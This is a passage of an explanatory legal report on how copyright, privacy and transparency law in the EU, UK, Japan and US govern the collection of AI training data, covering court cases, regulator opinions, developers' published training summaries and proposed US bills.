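Article 4 permits the copying unless the rightholder opts out. An opt-out therefore has legal force, whereas under American law a crawler's compliance is largely voluntary. The EU AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these opt-outs. But an opt-out made through robots.txt still has that file's practical weaknesses.

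It is also uncertain how much of AI training the exception covers. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, in a case about song lyrics in ChatGPT. *Publishers versus AI* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that the court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright and that the exception did not apply, because training had reproduced the lyrics as well as extracting information from them. That reasoning is strongest for short, famous texts that a model can recite, and it may not help a novelist whose book the model cannot reproduce.

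A Hungarian court referred similar questions to the EU Court of Justice in 2025, in *Like Company v. Google*. A Hungarian press publisher complained that Google's chatbot had summarised one of its articles in detail. The Hungarian court asked whether training a chatbot involves reproducing works and, if so, whether the text-and-data-mining exception covers it. It also asked whether the chatbot's answer legally counts as making the article available to the public. The Court of Justice's interpretation of EU law binds courts in every member state.

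The United Kingdom's exception is narrower and covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed to add one for commercial training, with an opt-out similar to the EU's. Writers and musicians objected strongly, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then required ministers to report on the options.

Japan is more permissive than any of these. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act allows people to use a work when their purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses, and gives data analysis as an example. This covers commercial training, and rightholders have no general right to opt out. The exception does not apply where the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, but the scope of that limit is open to dispute.

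### The novel and the news article

The novelist's legal position depends largely on how the developer got the book. If an American developer buys a second-hand copy and scans it, Alsup's ruling would allow it to train on the text, and the novelist would receive nothing. If it downloads the book from a pirate library and keeps it, the novelist has a strong claim, as the settlement shows. To challenge the training itself, the novelist would have to use Chhabria's reasoning and show that AI-written books are taking sales. That would be easier to show for a conventional romance than for a well-known literary novel.

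In the EU, a developer can train on a lawfully obtained copy unless the rightholder has reserved that use. In Japan, a developer usually needs no permission.

The newspaper has a better chance than the novelist of proving harm, because a chatbot's account of yesterday's events competes directly with its article and because it may already sell licences to other AI companies. It also controls its own website, so it can reserve its rights in the machine-readable form that EU law recognises. But news is largely factual, which weakens the newspaper's position under the second fair use factor.

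Either might have to sue to find out whether a developer used the work. In *Bartz*, the authors learned what Anthropic had copied because their lawsuit forced the company to produce evidence, and Alsup noted that it had resisted detailing which copies it had used for training.

### Outside copyright's reach

Copyright is national, so a developer may avoid one country's rules by copying in another. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion, but dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Tobitt reports that the judge rejected the argument that the model itself was an infringing copy, because it did not store Getty's pictures. The judge suggested that Getty might still be able to sue where the training had happened, and Getty has a similar case in the United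 States.

The EU has tried to limit this kind of avoidance. Under a recital to the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the law's articles, providers selling models in the EU should respect European opt-outs wherever they train. But recitals guide interpretation and cannot create duties on their own, so it is unclear how far the AI Office could enforce this one against a developer that trains in Japan or the United States.

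Anyone may train on material that has no copyright owner, such as books whose copyright has expired and American court opinions, which is why ROSS did not need the headnotes. In the United States, text that a model generates without a human author also has no copyright. Copyright therefore does little to restrict training on synthetic data, although the terms of service of the company whose model produced the data might restrict it.

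Copyright doesn't protect facts either, even when somebody worked hard to find them. In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon allowed 14 publishers to pursue their case against the AI company Cohere because some of its outputs were nearly identical to their articles, but she said Cohere was entitled to republish the underlying facts. Stein had earlier dismissed a claim over chatbot summaries of articles by the Center for Investigative Reporting because the summaries differed from the articles in style, length and structure, according to *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries* (Diab, 2026). A model can therefore give readers all the facts they wanted from an article without infringing its copyright. The same applies to facts about the chemistry of a dangerous weapon, so copyright can't keep that knowledge out of a training set.

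Copyright is also not much use to the person who wrote the forum post. They may well own the copyright in their sentences, but they would want to protect the link between their name and an illness, which is a fact, and copyright does not protect facts.

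## Does privacy law limit training on personal data?

Privacy law can protect facts that copyright does not, such as the fact that a named person has an illness. In the European Union, it covers personal facts even when anyone can read them online, so a developer needs a legal basis to use them. Most American privacy laws exempt information that is already public.

### Legitimate interest

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, and it generally binds foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. Copying a forum post, storing it and training on it all count as "processing", which needs one of six legal grounds. Consent is the best known, but a developer that copies billions of pages cannot ask everyone who appears on them. Developers therefore rely on legitimate interest, which permits processing without consent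 if it passes a three-part test. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut*, a legal commentary from October 2026, explains the test:

1. **A legitimate interest.** The developer's aim must be lawful, real and precisely stated. "Building a chatbot that answers customers' questions" is a better candidate than "innovation".
2. **Necessity.** No suitable alternative would intrude less on people's rights. If the developer could train an equally good model on text without names, it should remove the names.
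3. **Balance.** The rights of the people in the data must not override the developer's interest. Much depends on how sensitive the data is, whether people could reasonably expect this use of it, and what safeguards the developer has added.

The developer must satisfy all three parts and carries the burden of proof. But the developer does the assessment itself, and a regulator usually sees the result only if it asks.

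### When the model itself contains personal data

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, applied this test to AI in Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024. It accepted that legitimate interest can justify training, but only case by case. A developer is more likely to pass the test if, for example, it lets people object before training starts.

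The Board also considered whether the GDPR still applies to a finished model. It did not accept as a general rule the argument, made a few months earlier by Hamburg's privacy regulator, that a language model stores only weights and no personal data. PSC Europe's *Processing personal data in AI models* explains that, under the Opinion, a regulator has to assess how likely it is that someone could get personal data out of the model, either through deliberate attacks or by accident when asking ordinary questions. Deliberate attacks include membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data. A model counts as anonymous only if both risks are insignificant, so one that could reproduce the forum post with the name included would not qualify.

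Whether a model is anonymous matters most when it was trained unlawfully. If it still contains personal data, the original breach may make its later use unlawful too, according to Legal 500's *Processing of Personal Data in the Context of Artificial Intelligence Models*. Alston & Bird's *EU regulators outline GDPR requirements for AI web scraping* warns that regulators can act even against a business that only buys access to the model, if it never checked how the developer trained it.

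If a developer breaches privacy law while training a model but then makes the model anonymous, the breach should not affect the model's later use, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. The developer could therefore keep the product, but it would risk a fine, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) opinion allows regulators to order the deletion of the data or even of the model.

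### The stricter rule for health data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, sex life and a few other sensitive matters. Its ten exceptions do not include legitimate interest (Michael and Kostekoglou, 2026, *The Digital Omnibus*).

The exception most useful to developers covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". The EU Court of Justice reads this narrowly and requires a clear act by which the person chose to address the general public. Describing one's own illness on an open forum may meet this test, but posting about it in a members-only support group does not, and neither does posting about a friend's illness.

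A crawler can't reliably distinguish these cases. noyb, an Austrian privacy group, reports that Meta has said it cannot separate sensitive data from other user data. If regulators applied Article 9 literally, they could probably stop most training on web-scale data. Opinion 28/2024 doesn't address the problem because it leaves sensitive data out of its scope, according to A&O Shearman.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* in July 2026. Under the draft, accidentally collecting sensitive data is not automatically unlawful, but the developer needs safeguards before, during and after training. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* lists several measures that also help with the balancing test, including filters, published lists of scraped sites, opt-out tools and steps to stop the model memorising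 text.

The Board concedes in the draft that a developer may not know what it has collected and cannot easily make a model unlearn it. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) objects that the Board does not always adjust its requirements to account for these difficulties. The public consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026.

### Cologne and Rome

From 27 May 2025, Meta planned to train AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. The digital rights group noyb sent a cease-and-desist letter, but Meta said it complied with the law, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta takes on European digital rights watchdog over user data* (2025). A German consumer organisation then asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction.

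The court refused on 23 May. It found that Meta had a legitimate aim and that no milder method would work as well, because training needs more data than anyone can reliably anonymise. In balancing the interests, it gave weight to Meta's safeguards. Meta used only public posts, left out direct identifiers such as users' names and email addresses, and let people object or make their posts private. For sensitive data about third parties, such as a user's post about a friend's illness, the court held that the Article 9 ban would apply only once the third party asked Meta to remove the material.

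The ruling came from a quick review in urgent proceedings, and other courts may disagree. It also helps Meta more than it helps a developer that scrapes someone else's forum, because Meta could notify its users through their accounts. The forum's users have no account with the developer and will probably never see its objection form.

A court has overturned the main decision against a developer. In December 2024 the Italian privacy regulator announced that it had fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal ground, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026.

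The Court of Rome annulled the Italian Data Protection Authority's order against OpenAI without deciding whether the training was lawful. Advant Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court decided the case entirely on jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU base normally leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU base when the Italian investigation began, but later set one up in Ireland. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the Italian decision as the only final enforcement action of its kind in Europe.

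On paper, the GDPR is among the strongest rules on training data, because regulators can demand evidence and fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, but the only GDPR fine for a generative AI service no longer stands. Arnal argues in *AI at Risk in the EU* that slow and inconsistent enforcement holds companies back more than the GDPR itself does. British regulators, working under broadly the same rules, quickly let Meta train on public data, while the EU took months to produce an opinion that national regulators still had to interpret. But the Rome case shows that confusion about who is in charge can also protect companies.

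### Writing AI training into the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making the legal ground explicit as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposals to simplify several EU digital laws. The package's amendments to the AI Act entered into force in July 2026, but its changes to the GDPR are in a separate text that is not yet law.

The new provision, originally Article 88c, would state that companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. National governments opposed it in April 2026, according to Agence Europe (2026), and in May it was reduced to a recital. The Irish government, which chaired the negotiations from July, restored it in September as Article 88 bis. On 21 October the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted a negotiating position that includes it, according to its *Digital rulebook*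 (2026).

Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February. The Council and Parliament can begin negotiating only then, and they had not started by late November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

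Supporters say developers need certainty. The law firm Noerr's *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* calls reliance on consent barely workable and argues that a right to object would protect people. Irish ministers say the wider package will cut compliance costs and make European companies more competitive. Agence Europe reports that even the EU's privacy regulators said in February they favoured the provision if it came with safeguards.

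Schrems calls the provision "digital expropriation". In *KI*, a statement from September, noyb argues that companies would no longer have to weigh their interests against people's rights in each case. It expects American and Chinese companies that already hold decades of personal data to benefit most. Schrems also objects that the provision would favour a technology, whereas the GDPR normally judges a use of data by its purpose. Personalised advertising that now needs consent might become lawful without it if a company used AI to do it, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*.

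noyb's reading goes further than the text does. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026), the September draft allowed processing "in accordance with Article 6(1)(f)", which is the article that contains the three-part test. European Law Blog has a narrower and more convincing objection. If the law declares in advance that developing AI is a legitimate interest, companies will have less to prove at the first step, and this could influence the balancing at the third. The provision also covers the operation of AI systems, so it reaches what people type into chatbots, including what they type about others.

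A less prominent amendment, the proposed Article 9(2)(k), could matter more because it would create an exception for sensitive data that remains in AI training sets despite a developer's efforts to avoid it. Developers can already rely on legitimate interest, but no existing exception clearly covers health data that a crawler has picked up by accident. Under the Commission's version, a developer that found such data would have to remove it or, if removal took disproportionate effort, keep it out of the model's answers. The Council has added safeguards, and its version excludes sensitive data that people give to a system while using it, according to European Law Blog.

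### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy statute, and Congress has not passed any of the bills that would require consent for AI training. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, binds doctors, hospitals, insurers and companies that work for them, so it usually does not apply to a patient forum or an AI developer.

About twenty states have general privacy laws, but these largely exempt publicly available information. California's law, for example, does not cover information that a business reasonably believes a person has made available to the general public. A company that crawls an open forum therefore needs no legal ground for copying it. Some kinds of data are exceptions. Illinois requires consent to collect face scans, and people there sued Clearview AI, which had built a face-search tool from photographs on the open web.

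The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has made companies delete models as well as data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, over allegations that the company had misled users about facial recognition and kept photographs after people deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photographs and the models it had built with them. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers had to delete algorithms built on data that its app had collected from children without their parents' permission. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar requirement in 2023 over facial recognition that had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

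Deleting a model takes away what the company gained from the data, which a fine may not do. But these models were tiny compared with a frontier model, and none of the cases concerned text from the open web. The FTC would have a better case against a developer that promised not to train on users' chats and then did so. It may be less willing to seek deletion orders now, since the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of past FTC orders that burden AI innovation.

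### The forum post

Suppose a woman in France described her illness under her real name on an open forum ten years ago, and an American developer has now trained a model on the post. The developer would first need an exception to the ban on processing health data. It could argue that she manifestly made the information public. She could reply that she was writing for other patients, though that argument would be stronger if the forum had required a login.

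The developer would then have to pass the three-part test. A court that followed the Cologne ruling would probably accept the developer's interest and its need for large amounts of text. The balancing part is less certain, because she could hardly have expected in 2016 that her post would help to train a chatbot. A developer that had filtered out names and medical details would be in a much stronger position than one that had kept everything.

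She has the right to ask whether the developer holds her data, to object to its use and to request its deletion. These rights are of little use if she doesn't know that a crawler visited the forum. The GDPR normally requires companies to tell people when they get their data from another source, unless this would take disproportionate effort.

A developer could rely on California's exemption for public information to train on public information about a resident's illness. She would have more protection if she had described her illness to a chatbot, because California lets people request the deletion of information that a business has collected from them.

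### Why deletion is hard

A developer can delete a post from its stored dataset and leave it out of the next training run. Removing the post's influence from an existing model is much harder, because training spreads that influence across the weights and engineers cannot isolate it. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* concludes that the right to object becomes largely theoretical once training has finished.

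The reliable solution is to retrain the model without the post, but nobody will spend months of computing on one request. Researchers have developed methods that need less computing, known as machine unlearning, which adjust a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. It is difficult to prove that these methods have worked, because a model may stop giving the information when asked directly but reveal it again after a reworded prompt or further training. If other websites quoted the post, the developer would have to find those copies too.

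Developers mostly offer to control what the model says. OpenAI, for example, has a form on which people can ask it to keep their personal information out of ChatGPT's answers. A filter can then block a name or a particular claim, but it may block too much. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to produce certain names, which also affected other people with those names. Filters also work only on the developer's own service. Once a company has released a model's weights for download, as Meta did with Llama, anyone can run the model without the filters.

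## Must developers say what they trained on?

The EU AI Act and California's AB 2013 require developers to describe their training data publicly, to help people find out whether a developer used their work or personal details. The EU law covers general-purpose models on the European market, and the California law covers generative AI systems available to Californians. Both require only a summary, and the largest developers have kept theirs vague.

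### What the EU requires

Article 53 of the AI Act requires a model provider to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it trained on, even if it releases the model under an open-source licence. The provider must also have a copyright policy, but does not have to publish it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the policy has to include using state-of-the-art technology to identify and respect opt-outs.

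The Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. As the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out, a provider fills in three sections:

1. General information about the provider, the model and the types of data. The provider indicates the amount of text, images, audio and video by ticking one of three very broad ranges. For text, the top range is anything over 10 trillion tokens.
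2. A list of data sources at every stage of training, including public datasets, licensed and other private datasets, crawled pages, user data and synthetic data.
3. The steps the provider took to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content.

The level of detail required depends on the source of the data. A provider must name the large public datasets it used. For licensed material, it need only say whether it has licences and for what types of content, because the rightsholders already know about the deals. It must name other private datasets only if their use is public knowledge, and it does not have to disclose the proportions of its sources.

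Outsiders could learn most from the template's disclosures about crawled pages. A provider has to list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains. A large developer that had crawled 20 million domains could leave out 18 million of them. The Commission recommends that providers answer rightsholders' questions about unlisted domains, but they don't have to.

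The 10% figure, however, appears in a footnote. The main text of the notice describes a summary of the top domains "in a summarised narrative form", so developers have some basis to argue that they need not name them.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market in August 2025. If they no longer have some of the information, they must state and justify the gap, according to the European Commission's FAQ. The AI Office can check that a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether the provider trained on a particular work.

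### The first requests for information

The duty carried no penalty for its first year, and the best-known developers mostly ignored it. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries, while several small open-source teams had published good ones. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the Commission could start imposing fines.

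The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that August. According to Mondaq, one set went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and had not joined informal talks with the Office. The Office told them to supply summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Another set concerned safety and security. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives "more than 30" as the total for all the requests, so the Office may have asked fewer companies about missing summaries than Mondaq suggests.

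The accounts also disagree about when the Commission sent the requests. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents some of the providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that the Commission had already sent them, which rules out the later date. The confusion may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, on the weekend of 29 August.

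In practice, companies had to reply, though this is not obvious from the document's title, which Mätzler reports was "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for certain AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but these requests went to providers of general-purpose models, which come under Article 91. Mondaq explains that Article 101 lets the Commission fine such a provider for ignoring a request or for giving an incomplete or misleading answer.

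The Commission's requests to companies were not findings that anyone had broken the law. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October and that it had contacted Chinese companies, among others.

### What developers have published

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long, and Anthropic published a similar document for Claude Opus 5. The table compares their main entries.

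| Field | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, plus unnamed datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Commercial licences | "Other": partnerships that may include access to archives | Yes, for text and images |
| Crawling period | About March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 |
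| Most relevant domains | Types of site, no names | Types of site, no names |
| User data | Use of products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to settings | Chats and coding sessions if users allow it or send feedback; staff use of internal models |
| Models used to make synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed others | No names |
| Other sources | Material created by OpenAI, vendors and hired professionals | "Acquired physical texts" |

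The summaries do contain some new information. Anthropic lists "acquired physical texts", which presumably include printed books like those it scanned before the *Bartz* ruling, and discloses that it may train on data from its own employees' use of unreleased models. OpenAI used a US government list of piracy websites as a "signal" in deciding which sites to exclude. Some entries are puzzling, though. For example, OpenAI's crawling period begins more than two years before the company was founded, and OpenAI doesn't explain why.

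Both companies avoid the most useful question by describing types of site in the field for domain names. OpenAI lists technical repositories, legal and government resources, document-sharing services, "community and general-interest sites" and regional portals. Anthropic lists technical documentation, open-source software, reference sites, document-sharing sites and maths sites. It adds that the data includes domains ending in .com, .org and .net, but a site owner can learn almost nothing from that.

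Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family in one document. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab object that this hides differences in how Google trained each model. The ranges used to report the amount of training data also reveal little. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, found that Gemini 3 Pro fell into the same range as a model with only three billion weights.

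*GPAI Training Transparency*, from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, grades the summaries. GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C. Apertus, a Swiss model with open documentation, gets an A and an A+. The lab has found 80 summaries and lists 46 models that it thinks should have one but do not, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. The grades and the list reflect the lab's reading of the law, which the AI Office may not share. A provider can also sometimes cover several related models with one summary.

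AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most providers that used Common Crawl did not say which version they used. Each version contains a different collection of pages, so an outsider who knew the version could look up what was in it.

### What the novelist, the newspaper and the forum user could learn

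The novelist would learn that Anthropic trained on printed texts, but not which titles or how many. OpenAI does not mention books. Even a complete list of domains would be of limited help, because the novel might have come from a scanned copy or from someone else's website.

A large newspaper should have the best chance of finding its name in the summary, since its site would very probably be in the top 10% by amount of content. Yet neither OpenAI nor Anthropic includes news among the types of site it lists, although OpenAI is defending lawsuits over its use of news articles. The newspaper would learn more from its own server logs. If it has licensed its archive to a developer, it already knows about that use, but a competitor would not learn about it from the summary.

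OpenAI's reference to "community" sites gives the forum user a hint. A complete list would probably name a huge forum but might leave out a small one for patients. Even if it named hers, she could not tell whether her post had passed the developer's filters. She could look for the page in Common Crawl's public index, but unless she knew which version of Common Crawl the developer had used, she could not tell whether it had used that copy. The Commission hoped that the summaries would help people exercise their data protection rights. For now, she can at most use them to decide which companies might be worth sending a request for her data.

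### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites, as Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to systems released since the start of 2022. The required items include the data's general sources and characteristics, its approximate size and how the datasets serve the system's purpose. Developers must also disclose whether the data includes copyrighted or licensed material, personal information, aggregate consumer information or synthetic data. They must also give the dates of collection and state whether it is continuing, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026).

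The law does not specify how detailed the summary must be, and it sets no penalty of its own. Sokhansanj expects California's attorney general to enforce it, if at all, through the state's general law against unfair competition. OpenAI and Anthropic responded with broad descriptions that avoided details of particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). A draft bill in the US House of Representatives would override the disclosure law.

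xAI, the maker of Grok, sued California on 29 December 2025 to block it. The company makes two constitutional arguments. It says that its choice of datasets is a trade secret, so forcing it to publish that information takes its property without compensation. It also says that the law compels it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment.

The law reaches back to 2022, which strengthens the trade-secret argument somewhat, since a developer could reasonably have expected to keep its earlier choices private. But Sokhansanj points out that xAI has to show that the law requires it to reveal something valuable. That will be hard if California accepts summaries as general as those of OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI has since published an EU summary for Grok 4.5, which makes it harder still.

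On free speech, US courts are generally lenient towards laws that make businesses disclose "purely factual" and uncontroversial information. xAI wants them to limit this leniency to advertising and commercial offers. If it wins, the ruling could also weaken safety disclosure laws such as SB 53, which require companies to publish information too. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear this outcome.

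On 5 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that this is not a ruling that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, and filed its opening brief on 15 May. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* gives 15 July as the date for California's response. On 22 July the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief supporting the disclosure requirement. The law remains in force during the appeal unless a court suspends it.

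### How open companies were before the summaries

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures more broadly what AI companies disclose. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton score companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering training data, the model and its use after release. For the December 2025 edition, they contacted 23 companies and scored 13, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). They asked companies to report on their own practices, gathered public information about six that did not report, then let companies comment on the scores.

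Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 41 out of 100, down 17 points from the year before. The researchers had made several indicators stricter, so the fall does not necessarily mean that companies disclosed less. The drop in participation is easier to interpret, as 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies again tended to score poorly on disclosing how they acquire data and what it contains. These results predate the summaries that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published in 2026, which might raise some scores on data, though probably not by much.

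### Trade secrets, security and detail

Developers have good reason to keep some of this secret. Any competitor can crawl the web, but choosing the best sources, filtering them and mixing them in the right proportions takes expensive experiments. In its court filings, xAI called AB 2013 a "roadmap" for its competitors, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. A full account of a developer's sources, filters and proportions might well be one. Precise details of the filters could also help an attacker plant harmful text that passes them.

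These arguments are much weaker against naming websites. The EU template already lets developers keep their proportions and filtering methods secret, and a list of two million domains gives a competitor little help in deciding how much of each to use. An attacker looking for somewhere to plant text can start with Common Crawl, which OpenAI and Anthropic both name. Developers may also stay silent because the owner of any site they name could sue them. Blankvoort and colleagues think a wish to avoid liability has contributed to the secrecy. The motive is understandable, but the Commission created the summaries partly so that owners could enforce their rights.

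Jacqui Irwin, the sponsor of AB 2013, said consumers could use the disclosures to compare competing AI systems. But they can hardly do so when most developers report a mixture of public, licensed and synthetic data. A consumer's choice between two chatbots might depend on whether each company trains on users' conversations. The EU summaries are more informative about this than about most other topics.

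The open-source teams show that even a small staff can produce a detailed summary. But these teams already publish their data and have few secrets to protect, so their example doesn't show that OpenAI or Google could publish such a summary without giving away secrets.

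## What has been proposed to govern the collection of training data?

Several bills in Congress would let a novelist find out whether a developer trained on their book, and one would require the developer to get permission first. By late November 2026 Congress had passed none of them, and the White House wanted judges, rather than Congress, to decide whether developers need permission. India has considered letting developers train without permission as long as they pay. Engineers are working on signals that websites could use to specify what crawlers may do with a page.

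### A subpoena for training records

The U.S. Senate's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025), or TRAIN Act, is a bill that two Democrats and two Republicans introduced in July 2025. It would work like this:

1. A copyright owner swears to a good-faith belief that a developer trained a generative model on at least one of the owner's works, and promises to use any records only to protect the owner's rights.
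2. The owner takes this declaration and a draft subpoena to the clerk of a federal district court. If the paperwork is in order, the clerk must issue the subpoena. No judge considers whether the suspicion is reasonable.
3. The developer must promptly hand over copies of the works, or records that identify them with certainty. It does not have to reveal anyone else's works, and the owner must keep the records confidential.
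4. If the developer fails to comply, a court will presume that it copied the work unless it proves otherwise.

The presumption covers only copying, which does not by itself prove infringement. A developer could still argue fair use, and Anthropic and Meta both won on fair use for training even though they had plainly copied the books. The presumption alone might therefore do little to deter a developer, though the ordinary penalties for ignoring a subpoena would also apply.

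The woman who described her illness on a forum could probably use this procedure too, because she owns the copyright in her post and the bill does not require registration.

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Academy and the Authors Guild support the bill, according to Giella's *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (2026). Two House members introduced their own version in January 2026. According to Mondaq's *New House Bill On AI Transparency Aims To Pull Back The Curtain*, critics will probably object to the administrative burden, the exposure of trade secrets and a chilling effect on AI development. Senator Peter Welch's office points out in its summary of the *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (2025) that developers need only produce the requester's own works. This limit answers the trade-secret objection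 well but does less to reduce the burden, because the developer may have to search trillions of tokens for "any portion" of a work, and repeat the search for every owner who asks. Courts could penalise requests made in bad faith, but not requests from owners who sincerely but mistakenly suspect that their work was used.

Another bill, the CLEAR Act of Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis, would require developers to disclose the copyrighted works they used even if no owner asked. Before releasing a model, developers would have to notify the US Copyright Office of those works, according to TheWrap's *Adam Schiff's Proposed Bill Would Require Tech Companies to Disclose Copyrighted Works*. They would also have to file notices for models already on the market. The Copyright Office would put the notices in a public database, and developers that failed to file would face civil penalties. Almost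 every web page is under copyright, so a complete notice for a frontier model would be enormous.

In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a sponsor of the TRAIN Act, copied its subpoena provision into a much larger discussion draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The draft uses the same wording to presume that a developer that ignores a subpoena has copied the book. It would also amend the Copyright Act so that unauthorised copying to train AI "shall not constitute fair use", which would remove the developer's best defence. Together, the two provisions come close to a presumption of infringement.

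The draft would also cover synthetic data. If a developer built a model by distillation (training it on another model's outputs), the law would treat the new model as containing the copyrighted material used to train the old one. To avoid this, the developer would need "clear and convincing evidence" that it had used only authorised material, or that the new model neither contained nor could output any of the protected expression.

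Blackburn's office lists the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, among the proposal's supporters in *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*. The Authors Guild welcomed the draft's publication. The think tank Foundation for American Innovation argues in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) that provisions like the one on fair use would irreparably damage American technological leadership. Blackburn had argued the opposite three weeks earlier, when she published the draft. In *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she contrasted her approach with "AI amnesty" and argued that one federal rulebook can protect creators and still help the United States win the AI race. But the fair use clause has no exception for research and applies to AI in general, so a university that trained a small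 classifier on news articles would lose the fair use defence, just as OpenAI would.

### Permission first

The *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to get consent before using anyone's data. It covers any information that could reasonably be linked to a specific person and any copyrighted work created by an individual. People could sue a company that used their data without "express, prior consent" and recover the largest of their actual losses, three times the company's profits from the data, and $1,000. A court could also award punitive damages and legal costs.

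A company could not make consent a condition of using its product unless the product reasonably needed the data. If it planned to share the data, it would have to name each recipient in a notice separate from its privacy policy. People could also sue as a group even if they had accepted terms of service requiring private arbitration of disputes.

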